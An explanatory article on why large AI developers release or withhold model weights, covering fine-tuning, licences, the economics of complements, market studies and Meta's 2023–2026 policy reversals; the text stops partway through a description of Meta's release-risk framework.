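# Why large companies release AI model weights openly, and what openness shows about safety

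## What does a company hand over when it releases a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and modify. The download consists of the model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training and that determine how it responds. Meta, Nvidia, Amazon and the large Chinese developers all publish weights. Anthropic offers its Claude models only as a service. Google and OpenAI do the same with their strongest models but publish the weights of smaller ones. Companies also change course. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview from the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, uses OpenAI as the standard example. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, withheld those of GPT-3 in 2020 and published weights again with gpt-oss in 2025.

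Releasing a model's weights is both a commercial decision and a safety decision. The company loses some of its power to charge for the model and most of its control over what people do with it.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. It computes a probability for every piece that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The computation is almost entirely multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. During training, the developer's computers run the model over a very large body of text, compare each prediction with the piece that actually came next, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of comparisons, the weights contain what the model has learned about subjects such as grammar, chemistry and programming. Engineers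 don't write any of the weights by hand, and researchers can recover only a little of that knowledge by examining them.

The result is a file of weights. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion of them. According to TrustList's *Ergo launch*, an entry in a business directory, the file takes up 2.22 terabytes in its most precise version and 626 gigabytes in a version with the weights rounded more coarsely. Free programs can load such a file and do the arithmetic.

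Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a model that only predicts text into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Anyone else with the weights can also fine-tune the model, for instance to teach it a law firm's vocabulary or to undo the refusals.

Some safeguards against harmful use are in the weights themselves, as when fine-tuning has taught a model to decline to help with a weapon. Others are separate programs on the developer's computers that filter questions and answers or look for suspicious patterns across accounts.

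### One model in three forms

In the spring of 2026, Meta announced Muse Spark as a closed model. Customers of a closed model send text to the developer's computers and get text back, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer keeps the weights, the training code and the data, and it can filter inputs and outputs, suspend an account, correct a fault for every user at once, raise the price or retire the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, cautions that even providers who monitor their service have only a narrow view of what customers ultimately do with it.

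On 15 October 2026 Meta published 816 billion weights for the model under the name Muse Spark Open. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), anyone can download them from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, or from the catalogues of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the model. Users now have a working copy that they can fine-tune, run on confidential documents that never leave the building, and keep at the same version for as long as they like.

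*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, lists Meta's models under "open weights" rather than "open source" because Meta kept the training data and training code. Meta cannot alter or disable the copies that people already have, though it can still run its own service as it pleases, set different terms for the next version, or publish a corrected file and hope people switch to it.

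Many users of an open-weight model never download it. They rent it from a hosting company such as Together AI or Fireworks AI, and the host decides which filters to run and whom to cut off. The developer can also be a host. Amazon offers Ergo both through Bedrock, its hosting service, and as a download (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). So Amazon keeps its usual controls over customers who choose Bedrock but can't monitor how everyone else uses the model.

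For Muse Spark to become open-source AI in the strict sense, Meta would have to add the training code, detailed information about the training data, and a licence without restrictions on use. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the definition of open-source software, set this standard for AI in 2024. The standard requires enough information about the data for a skilled outsider to build a substantially similar system, but not the data itself, which the developer may have no right to share. With the code and this information, a user who has enough computers can change a step in the training and run it again. The developer keeps little beyond its staff, its hardware and any data it could not share. Its power to withdraw the model is as weak as if it had released only the weights.

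Few developers release that much. Lambert's examples are mostly research groups, such as the non-profit Ai2, which makes the OLMo models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe the definition requires. Nvidia comes closer than most large companies because it publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models. Many companies still call a release of weights "open source", a label that critics dispute. The missing data and code also limit what outsiders can learn from a model.

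### What a developer cannot take back

A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot take them back afterwards. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional" and treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment coordinated by the British government, no one can roll back all copies of publicly released weights or ensure that they all receive safety updates. A developer can fix a serious flaw in a closed model in one place. If the flaw is in an open-weight model, the developer can publish a new version, but the old one stays in use wherever people prefer it or don't know about the update.

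On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave only to researchers and officials who applied for them. A week later, on 3 March, the weights leaked to the public and Meta lost control of the file. Björkegren (2026) recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that Meta at first fought to take down the copies, and that in July it released the successor, Llama 2, for open download. The case shows that a private model stays private only as long as its developer, and everyone the developer shares it with, can keep the file secure.

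Because a developer cannot take back released weights, it has to judge the model on what it knows at release, before outsiders have spent months looking for dangerous uses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore lists tests of worst-case misuse before release among its priorities, including tests in which the developer deliberately retrains its own model to do harm. Tse and colleagues similarly conclude that an open-weight model should trigger precautions at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer has fewer ways to contain a mistake.

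Second, the released file does not include the company's filters or monitoring. Someone who runs Muse Spark Open at home sends no requests to Meta, so Meta cannot filter them or suspend the person's account. Some services also add hidden marks to generated text or images so that others can recognise them as AI-generated. If the service adds the mark after the model generates the output, a copy on a private computer produces output without it.

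A model's trained refusals come with its weights, and they are the main safeguard in an open release. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training for this reason. But anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning and share the altered model, so others can use it without repeating the work. Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training unintentionally, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which this happened with ordinary, harmless datasets.

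Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models, those at or near the highest level of capability, to come mainly from well-resourced actors. That barrier is getting lower, at least for running a model. When two desktop computers are enough, a criminal group can easily afford them, though they would be expensive for a household.

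### Licences

A licence sets out what the recipient may legally do with the weights. Permissive software licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT let people use, change and sell the weights with few conditions beyond keeping the copyright notice. Restricted licences may, for example, limit commercial use or forbid people to train competing models on the model's output.

One company may use both kinds of licence. Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that Meta chose Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion weights that runs on a single consumer graphics card. Meta wrote its own licence for the far larger Muse Spark Open, with "limited commercial terms" under which many developers pay nothing. Alibaba did the same with its Qwen 3.8 series, using Apache terms for a model of 27 billion weights and commercial restrictions for one of 2.4 trillion. Both companies put the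 commercial conditions on the model that competes most directly with paid products.

A licence restricts use less effectively than a filter does. It may deter an established business that fears a lawsuit, but it does not stop anyone from running the file. Its legal footing is also uncertain, because open-source licences rest on copyright and, as RedMonk points out, the law has not settled whether copyright applies to weights.

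### The position in December 2026

Among the large American companies, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia now publish the weights of big models. Google publishes those of Gemma, a family of small models derived from its closed Gemini models. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss but keeps GPT-6 Astra and its other leading models closed. Anthropic's Claude models are all closed. In China, Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM) have all published the weights of large models. In September, RedMonk still described open American models as mostly small and open Chinese ones as large, but Muse Spark Open and Ergo have since weakened that contrast.

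RedMonk was then tracking 96 models, 51% of them open in some way. That share depends on which models the firm chose to track, and it does not measure use. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. But that count leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Open models still trail the best closed ones, by an amount that depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest overall measurement. It takes an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time, and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.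 The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open model, so Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

Other measurements give a similar or longer lag. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months since January, using an index that combines many tests. In October 2025, it had reported a lag of about three months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standardised tests of ability), found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. A likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model to a public test or let its questions slip into the training data.

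Results from Amazon (2026) fit that explanation. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On programming tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Amazon designed and ran the second test itself, and it covers only programming, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other fields. In cyber capability, for example, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months.

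All these figures compare models that the public can use. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, as Raschka notes, so the gap between an open model and the best model inside a laboratory is probably larger.

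## What does a company gain by giving a model away?

A company that publishes a model's weights pays for the training and then lets everyone use the model, including competitors who charge for access to it. The company expects to earn the money back mainly by selling more of its other products or by building a better next model. Whether that works depends on what else it sells and how much customers would have paid it for access.

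### Cheap models and the products that go with them

The best-known commercial explanation comes from Joel Spolsky's *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on open-source software and the economics of complements. A complement is a product that people usually buy together with another, as visitors to Miami buy a flight and a hotel room. When flights get cheaper, more people travel, and hotels can fill more rooms or charge more for them. So a company gains when its product's complements are cheap. They are cheapest when many suppliers sell versions that customers can't tell apart, because the suppliers can then compete only on price. Spolsky argued that large companies pay programmers to write free software in order to push a complement's price towards that level.

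One of his examples is Microsoft, which licensed its operating system to IBM without exclusivity so it could sell the same system to hundreds of other PC makers. Competition among those makers made PCs cheap, which increased demand for the operating system. IBM later spent millions on open-source business software because it was turning into a consulting company, and cheap software meant more work for its consultants.

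An AI model needs computers to run on, so computing power is its complement. Nvidia sells the chips, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba rent out the machines. Free weights lower a customer's total cost. Björkegren cites two studies in which open-weight models cost 70 to 90% less to use than closed models of equal ability. Some customers who would not pay for a closed model will run an open one at the lower price, and that additional use requires more computing power.

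The strategy works only if the company keeps something it can charge for. Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, funded free software and promoted Java, which lets the same program run on any company's hardware. Spolsky warned that Sun was making both software and hardware interchangeable and would have nothing left to sell at a good price. A free model also doesn't always lead investors to expect more hardware sales. A week after DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value as investors questioned how much companies would keep spending on AI.

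The complement argument is also easy to fit to a decision after the fact. Spolsky says the browser company Netscape released its code to keep browsers cheap, then concedes that Netscape's managers may just have gone along with what their programmers wanted.

### Rivals, standards, staff and outside help

A free model limits what rivals can charge for a similar one, and a company that earns nothing from selling access loses little by releasing it. Netscape was in a comparable position when Microsoft was already giving away its browser. If Microsoft's browser had become the only one, Microsoft could have made users pay in another way, such as through a higher price for Windows. A company that builds products on AI has the same reason to keep a free alternative available. But a free model does little to hold down the price of a much better closed one.

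An open model can also become a standard. When many people use a model, other developers write tools for it and publish fine-tuned versions, and the owner's next model may work with those tools from the day it is released. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls the leading developers' motive "strategic market openness" and expects it to last. Foster also describes a critical view that such openness mainly cements those developers' power. But standards also help imitators. IBM documented the design of its PC so that other companies would make parts for it, and some of them used the same documents to copy the whole machine.

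Openness may also help a company recruit, though this is harder to document. Many researchers want others to read and use their work, so a laboratory that publishes may attract people who would turn down a secretive one. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) cites earlier work in which companies released software partly to show their technical skill, and a reputation for skill should help with hiring. The economic models below have no separate term for hiring, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

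Finally, outsiders may improve the technology. People who work with the model publish training methods, datasets and reports of faults, which the company can use to build the next version. This help is less direct than in ordinary open-source software, where outsiders correct the code itself, because nobody can correct a model's weights line by line.

Habibi looked for a burst of such work after Meta announced LLaMA. He or she compared about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on language models with about 4,800 contributors to popular software projects outside AI, leaving out Meta's employees. The measure was weekly activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. After the release, the language-model researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140% relative to the other group, depending on the method and the period.

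OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA, which could explain part of the rise. Habibi therefore repeated the comparison using only the days before GPT-4 appeared and still found an increase, though a smaller one. The data do not show which researchers used LLaMA. They also cannot show how much Meta gained, since its competitors could read the same public work.

### The release decision as an inequality

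A company that cares only about profit should release a model when

C + F > A

C is the extra profit on complements. F is the expected future benefit, for example from outside improvements, a standard or weaker rivals. A is the profit from selling access that the company gives up. The cost of training is left out because the company has already paid it and it is the same either way. A is usually smaller than the full profit from access, since a developer can still charge customers to run an open model on the developer's computers.

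The numbers in this example are invented. A cloud company has a model that would bring in $400 million of profit next year if it sold access and kept the weights private. If it publishes the weights, some customers move to cheaper hosts and the profit from access falls to $100 million, so A is $300 million. The free model also brings in $1 billion of extra cloud rentals, of which the company keeps 20% as profit, so C is $200 million. There is a 50% chance that outsiders' work will save the company $300 million on its next model, one year from now. The expected saving is $150 million, which is worth about $136 million today at a discount rate of 10%, so F is $136 million. C + F is $336 million, which is more than A, so the company releases the model.

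A modest change can reverse the decision. If the model is so far ahead of its rivals that releasing it would lose the company $600 million, the company keeps the weights private. A start-up that rents out no computers has a C of zero, so it would gain only $136 million from a release and would also keep its weights private if A is $300 million. But if another developer has already published an equally good model, customers will no longer pay much for access. A might then fall to $50 million, and even the start-up would do better to release its weights.

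Other developers' free models also reduce C. A cloud company can rent computers to customers who run a competitor's open model, and so earn money without training a model itself. It should therefore count only the rentals that its own release adds.

The inequality leaves out legal liability, damage to the company's reputation and harm to other people. A company that takes these into account needs a larger gain to justify releasing the model.

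### What five companies sell and what they give away

| Company | Main paid products | Weights it has published | What it keeps closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips and computer systems | Nemotron models | Chip designs and most of CUDA, the software that programs use to run on its chips |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing, subscriptions | Gemma, a family of small models | Gemini, its strongest models |
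| Microsoft | Business software, cloud computing | Phi, a family of small models | MAI-1-preview, a larger model from 2025 |
| Alibaba | Online retail, cloud computing | Many Qwen models, including Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and API access | gpt-oss | GPT-6 Astra and its other leading models |

Nvidia is the simplest case. It earns most of its money from chips, so it gives up little by publishing models, and it can gain when people use more AI, whichever model they choose. But it keeps CUDA proprietary, which makes it harder for customers to switch to another maker's chips.

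OpenAI is nearly the opposite case because its main product is access to its models. If it published the weights of its best model, every cloud company could sell access to it too. The gpt-oss models are weaker than OpenAI's paid models, so they draw away fewer paying customers than its best model would, and they let OpenAI serve people who want to run a model on their own machines.

Google and Microsoft have large cloud businesses, so C could be high for both. But Google also sells access to Gemini and uses it to improve its other products. Releasing a small open model puts little of that income at risk. Microsoft can earn cloud revenue from other developers' models, open or closed, so it has less reason to train and give away a large model of its own.

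Alibaba changed its policy on its largest models twice between August and November 2026. It had kept the weights of its top models private since late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In August it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. This was the first downloadable model in Alibaba's "Max" tier, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, from the same publisher, although the open version handled only text.

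Then on 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model. It has 2.4 trillion weights, the same number as Qwen3.8-Max. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba sells it through its own cloud service at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Alibaba also offers the model in its own apps. According to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), the company promised smaller versions soon.

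If those smaller versions are open, Alibaba, like Google, will have a closed model at the top and free ones below it. The free models attract developers to the Qwen family and to Alibaba's cloud, and customers who need the strongest version have to buy it from Alibaba.

### Which models companies release

Habibi studied 86 language models and found that the more a model outscored the best open model at the time, the less likely its developer was to release it openly. The scores came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, marked out of 100. A lead that was 10 points larger went with an estimated 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release.

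For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to release a model than other organisations. Big Tech companies, however, were about 21 points more likely to do so than other for-profit developers with models of similar quality. This fits the complement argument, since large technology companies have more products that a better model can improve. But "Big Tech" in this study means only Google, Meta and Microsoft, so one company's policy could account for much of the difference.

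Qwen4-Max does not fit the pattern neatly. Alibaba says the model beat Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, on programming tests. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a computer's command line, Stan gives scores of 48.5 for Qwen4-Max and 67.2 for Kimi. Alibaba kept its model closed even though its lead over the best open one was doubtful at best. Customers who already use Alibaba's cloud may pay for a model that doesn't lead, or Alibaba may have had other reasons.

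Habibi also built a mathematical model of the decision. In it, a company owns some share of the applications that could use its AI model. The company can keep the weights closed and earn fees from outsiders, or give up those fees and let outsiders improve the AI model too. Releasing the weights is better for the company when the AI model is below a certain level of quality. Above that level, the fees are worth more than the outside improvements.

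The incentive to release a model also depends on the company's size, and it is strongest for companies in the middle. A small company has few applications that would benefit from faster progress, so it prefers to charge fees. A company that owned nearly all the applications would do most of the useful work itself and gain little from outsiders. Habibi argues that even the largest technology companies are in the middle range, because AI has uses in so many industries.

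Closed developers also have a reason to hold their prices down. In Habibi's economic model, a customer who finds the closed AI model too expensive moves to the open one and helps to improve it. The closed developer therefore charges less than the price that would bring in the most money today, to slow the progress of its free competitor.

### How large are the gains?

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure how much of the benefit comes immediately. They collected monthly data from July 2023 to October 2025 on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging marks for its weights, licence, data, design, fine-tuning and ease of running. They measured adoption by the number of developers on Hugging Face who built on the model each month.

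Jamison and Yu found that more open models tended to be adopted more, but that this link was weaker for more capable models. In their equation, the effect of openness on adoption is 6.453 − 14.923q, where q is the model's score on an ability index that runs from 0 to 1. The effect is about 3.9 at the median score of 0.169, reaches zero at 0.43, and is negative for the best models in the data. They suggest that people gain less from having the weights of the strongest models because few can afford to run them.

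Across 62 pairs of successive models, each pair from a single company, having 100 more developers build on the first model was associated with a gain of about 0.05 in the second model's ability score. But the average model in this part of the data had only about 24 such developers, which implies a gain of roughly 0.01. It would take far more outside developers to make a large difference.

Finally, they compared the gains with the costs and concluded that short-term benefits cover less than half of the immediate cost of openness, so expected future benefits must account for the rest. Only Qwen's short-term return was clearly above zero. The estimates for DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

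The "less than half" figure rests on strong assumptions. Companies do not publish what openness costs them, so Jamison and Yu worked out what the cost would have to be for the companies' choices to make sense. To do this, they assumed a short-term gain of 2.5 units per adopter. When they used the resulting costs to estimate that gain, they got 0.03. They tried repeating the calculation with the new number, but it did not settle on a stable answer. The estimate of future benefits also assumes that the companies chose well. If Meta or DeepSeek overestimated what openness would bring, the method would count their mistake as a long-term benefit.

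The study also covers only models with downloadable weights, so it does not compare open models with closed ones. The models differ in openness through their licences, data and documentation. The study can therefore help explain why one company chooses a freer licence than another, but it is less useful for explaining why a company publishes weights at all.

### Openness as a way to keep customers

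Xu and colleagues study a company that sells access to its AI model and worries about losing customers to a new competitor. Their analysis is purely theoretical and covers two periods.

In the first period, the company sets a high or low fee and decides how open to be. Openness includes documentation and tools as well as weights. A customer then adapts the model for its own product, such as an assistant for office workers. Greater openness makes adapting the model cheaper, so the customer does more of it and uses the model more. In the process, the customer learns how the model behaves and where it fails.

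In the second period, a newcomer offers a rival model at the low fee. The customer's experience makes it cheaper to stay with the first company. But the information and tools that this company published also make it cheaper to adapt the newcomer's model. The customer stays if

kQ ≥ η

Q is the amount of adaptation and use in the first period, k is how much each unit of use lowers the cost of staying, and η (eta) is the first company's openness. The company can therefore keep the customer by being less open or by charging less, which increases Q.

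The most profitable strategy depends on k. When k is low, the customer learns little that ties it to the model, and keeping the customer would cost too much. The company opens the model fully, charges the high fee while it can and lets the customer leave, a strategy that Xu and colleagues call "Harvest". When k is higher, keeping the customer is profitable. Under "Defend", the company still charges the high fee but restricts openness so that the newcomer benefits less. When k is higher still, the company chooses "Dominate". It charges the low fee to encourage use, and the customer's experience then ties it to the model so strongly that the company can be more open again.

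Openness can thus fall and then rise as customers' experience becomes more valuable. With one set of illustrative values from Xu and colleagues, openness starts at 1.5 under Harvest and drops to about 0.32 when the company switches to Defend. It then climbs slowly to 0.42 and jumps to 1.14 when the company switches to Dominate. The scale doesn't correspond directly to anything in the real world, but the pattern suggests one reason a company might open one model, restrict the next and later open up again without changing its principles.

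The explanation applies only where rival models are about equally good, because the theory holds their basic ability fixed. It also needs a value for k, which nobody has measured. Xu and colleagues propose measuring it by giving teams different amounts of experience with one model, then comparing how much work they need to adapt that model and a rival model. If programmers can move a product from one model to another in an afternoon, k is small and a company gains little by trying to keep them.

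### What investors seem to expect

If investors expected open and closed models to affect the economy differently, financial market prices might move differently after each kind of release. Björkegren examined 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed, and measured how the yield on US government bonds (the annual return investors get for lending to the government) changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after.

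Relative to its trend, the yield on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The statistical evidence for a difference between the two is stronger than the evidence for the rise around open releases, which was hard to tell apart from the trend in some tests.

Björkegren offers several possible causes. Open models may lead many companies to borrow for their own AI systems, which would push interest rates up. Investors may expect open models to bring faster growth or a greater chance of catastrophe, either of which would make saving for the distant future less attractive. The release dates may also have coincided with unrelated news. Share prices would be better evidence of which companies gain, but they moved too erratically to support a conclusion. The study is evidence that investors may treat the two kinds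 of release differently, but it does not show that releasing a model openly is profitable.

### Do companies close their best models for profit or for safety?

Selling access to the most capable models brings in the most money, and those models are also the most useful to someone who wants to do harm. A company that cared only about profit and one that cared only about safety might both keep them closed. The correlation Habibi found between a model's lead and its release fits either motive.

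OpenAI's early decisions show how hard it is to tell safety motives from commercial ones. As Björkegren recounts, the company released GPT-2 in stages and said it was concerned about harms such as destabilising influence campaigns. Other observers pointed out that developers became secretive just as their models became commercially useful. Both explanations fit the timing, and OpenAI may have had both motives.

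Habibi finds that a model's absolute quality makes no measurable difference to the chance of release once the calculation includes its lead over the best open model. Either profit or safety could explain this. Customers pay for the lead, so a company seeking profit has reason to consider it. A careful developer may also consider the lead rather than absolute capability, because the lead affects marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible.

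Alibaba's reason for keeping Qwen4-Max closed is just as unclear. Stan reports that Alibaba removed training data meant to improve the model's skill at cyberattacks and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model with fewer dangerous skills should be safer to release, so keeping it closed suggests a commercial motive. But people with the weights could undo the added safety training, which is a safety reason to keep the weights private.

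Cases in which the two motives conflict would be more informative. A company that closed a profitable model with little potential for misuse, such as one that only writes advertisements, would probably be acting for profit. If it withheld a dangerous model it had no way to sell, safety would be the more likely reason. To find such cases, researchers would need to know how dangerous each model was as well as how capable, and neither Habibi's data nor Jamison and Yu's includes a measure of danger.

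## Why did Meta open its models, close them and open them again?

Meta reversed its policy on open weights twice in 2026. It had published its Llama models since 2023, but it launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April and returned to open releases in August. Its executives explained their decisions publicly, so readers can compare their stated reasons with the company's circumstances at each step.

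Commercial circumstances explain most of the pattern. Meta gave models away when it had none to sell, kept Muse Spark private as it prepared to sell access, and published an older version once it had newer ones on sale. Safety was probably also a real reason for the closure in April, because Meta's own testers had found a serious risk. It is much less clear how Meta dealt with that risk before publishing the weights in October.

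| Date | Model | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers only, until the leak in March |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open, under Meta's own licence |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open, under Meta's own licence |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open, under Meta's own licence |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, with access for outside developers through an API |
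| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at launch |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open, under Apache 2.0 |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed at launch |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | Open, under the Muse Model License |

### The leak and the senators' letter

Meta announced LLaMA three months after critics pushed it to withdraw the public demo of Galactica, its model for scientists. It was more cautious this time, giving the weights only to approved applicants under a licence that banned commercial use. It said these limits would help prevent misuse. After the weights leaked through the message board 4chan, Meta defended its approach, saying it still balanced responsibility with openness.

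On 6 June the leaders of the US Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They argued that Meta should have expected the leak and asked how it had assessed the risks beforehand. They also complained that LLaMA had few safeguards. They said it wrote a note in which a swindler poses as someone's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused.

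Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence, so the letter did not make Meta more restrictive with weights. Unlike the original LLaMA, the conversational version of Llama 2 had safety training, but Meta would have needed that anyway for a model that businesses could offer to their customers.

The leak may have encouraged the open release by showing Meta how many people wanted the model. The timing doesn't prove this, and Meta had a separate commercial reason. OpenAI was far ahead in selling access to language models, and Meta had no such business to protect. The Llama 2 licence was free for almost everyone, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission. This affected only a few of the largest technology companies, Meta's main competitors.

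### Zuckerberg's case for openness in 2024

Zuckerberg gave his fullest defence of open models in July 2024, in a letter that accompanied Llama 3.1. He compared AI to operating systems, where Linux, which is free, had overtaken the proprietary versions of Unix that large companies once sold. He also complained that Apple's rules limited what Meta could build for phones, and did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way.

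On safety, he argued that outsiders could examine open models, and that governments and large companies would have enough computing power to keep smaller bad actors in check. He thought closed weights would give little protection against China, whose spies could probably steal them.

Zuckerberg also wrote in the letter that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research", and contrasted Meta with companies that sell access. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, a 2025 news article that quotes this passage. In terms of the release inequality, Meta was giving up almost no profit from access. In return, according to Fortune (2026), Llama gave Meta influence in the wider AI industry, even while rivals earned more from their closed models.

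This part of the argument holds only while Meta does not sell access to its models. The safety arguments don't depend on this, so if they had been the main reason for openness, a change in Meta's business should have made little difference.

In a podcast interview in April 2024, Zuckerberg said that Meta would stop releasing its models openly if a model's abilities changed in kind and releasing it no longer seemed responsible. His more cautious statements in 2025 were therefore not a complete break with his earlier position.

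### The warning of July 2025

In a public letter on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might soon consider its AI too powerful to release.

Meta had no superintelligent model at the time, and the passage was about risks that Zuckerberg expected in the future. But Meta's position in the industry had already changed. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) argued that the "real wake-up call" came when the Chinese developer DeepSeek took the lead in open-weight models. Critics had also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the answers to benchmark questions.

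In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Meta then offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

DeepSeek's success alone doesn't explain why Meta would close its models, because a company gives up less by releasing a model openly when a strong free rival already exists. But Meta was now paying to build something better than the free alternatives, and customers would pay more for that. An open model that trailed DeepSeek's would also bring Meta less prestige and less influence over other developers. The July letter is equally consistent with this change of plan and with a growing concern about safety, and it didn't commit Meta to either open or closed releases.

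### Muse Spark launches closed

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division Meta had created for Wang and the new researchers. According to Fortune (2026), they spent nine months rebuilding Meta's training methods, and Meta said the new methods matched the performance of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing power.

Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that on launch day Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open-source models, so Meta did not present the closure as permanent. But many developers had built products on Llama, and *Life After Llama* describes their concern about the change.

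The closed launch also prepared Meta to sell access to the model. Meta first gave selected customers a private preview of the API. In July it opened the API to outside developers with version 1.1, which could use external tools and, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, performed better than the first version in various fields. Zuckerberg's 2024 point that Meta did not rely on selling access was becoming less true. If Meta had published the weights in April, hosting companies could have sold access to the same model before Meta's own service was ready.

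### What Meta's testers found

The safety explanation for the closure has stronger evidence behind it than a general warning. Along with Muse Spark, Meta introduced a new version of its rules for releasing its most capable models. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta promised to apply the same standards to open models, API access and closed models.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers three kinds of danger: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. For each, Meta assigns a model one of three risk levels.

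- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios that Meta has described. Meta may release it.
- **High:** releasing the model could substantially contribute to one of them. Meta may release it only with safeguards that bring the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower".
- **Critical:** developing the model further could itself contribute to a catastrophe, or releasing it would make one possible in a way that nothing else does and safeguards cannot prevent. Even development may continue only if Meta can keep the risk acceptable.

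In one of the biological scenarios, a small group with low or moderate skills learns enough with the model's help to carry out complex laboratory work and make a known weapon.

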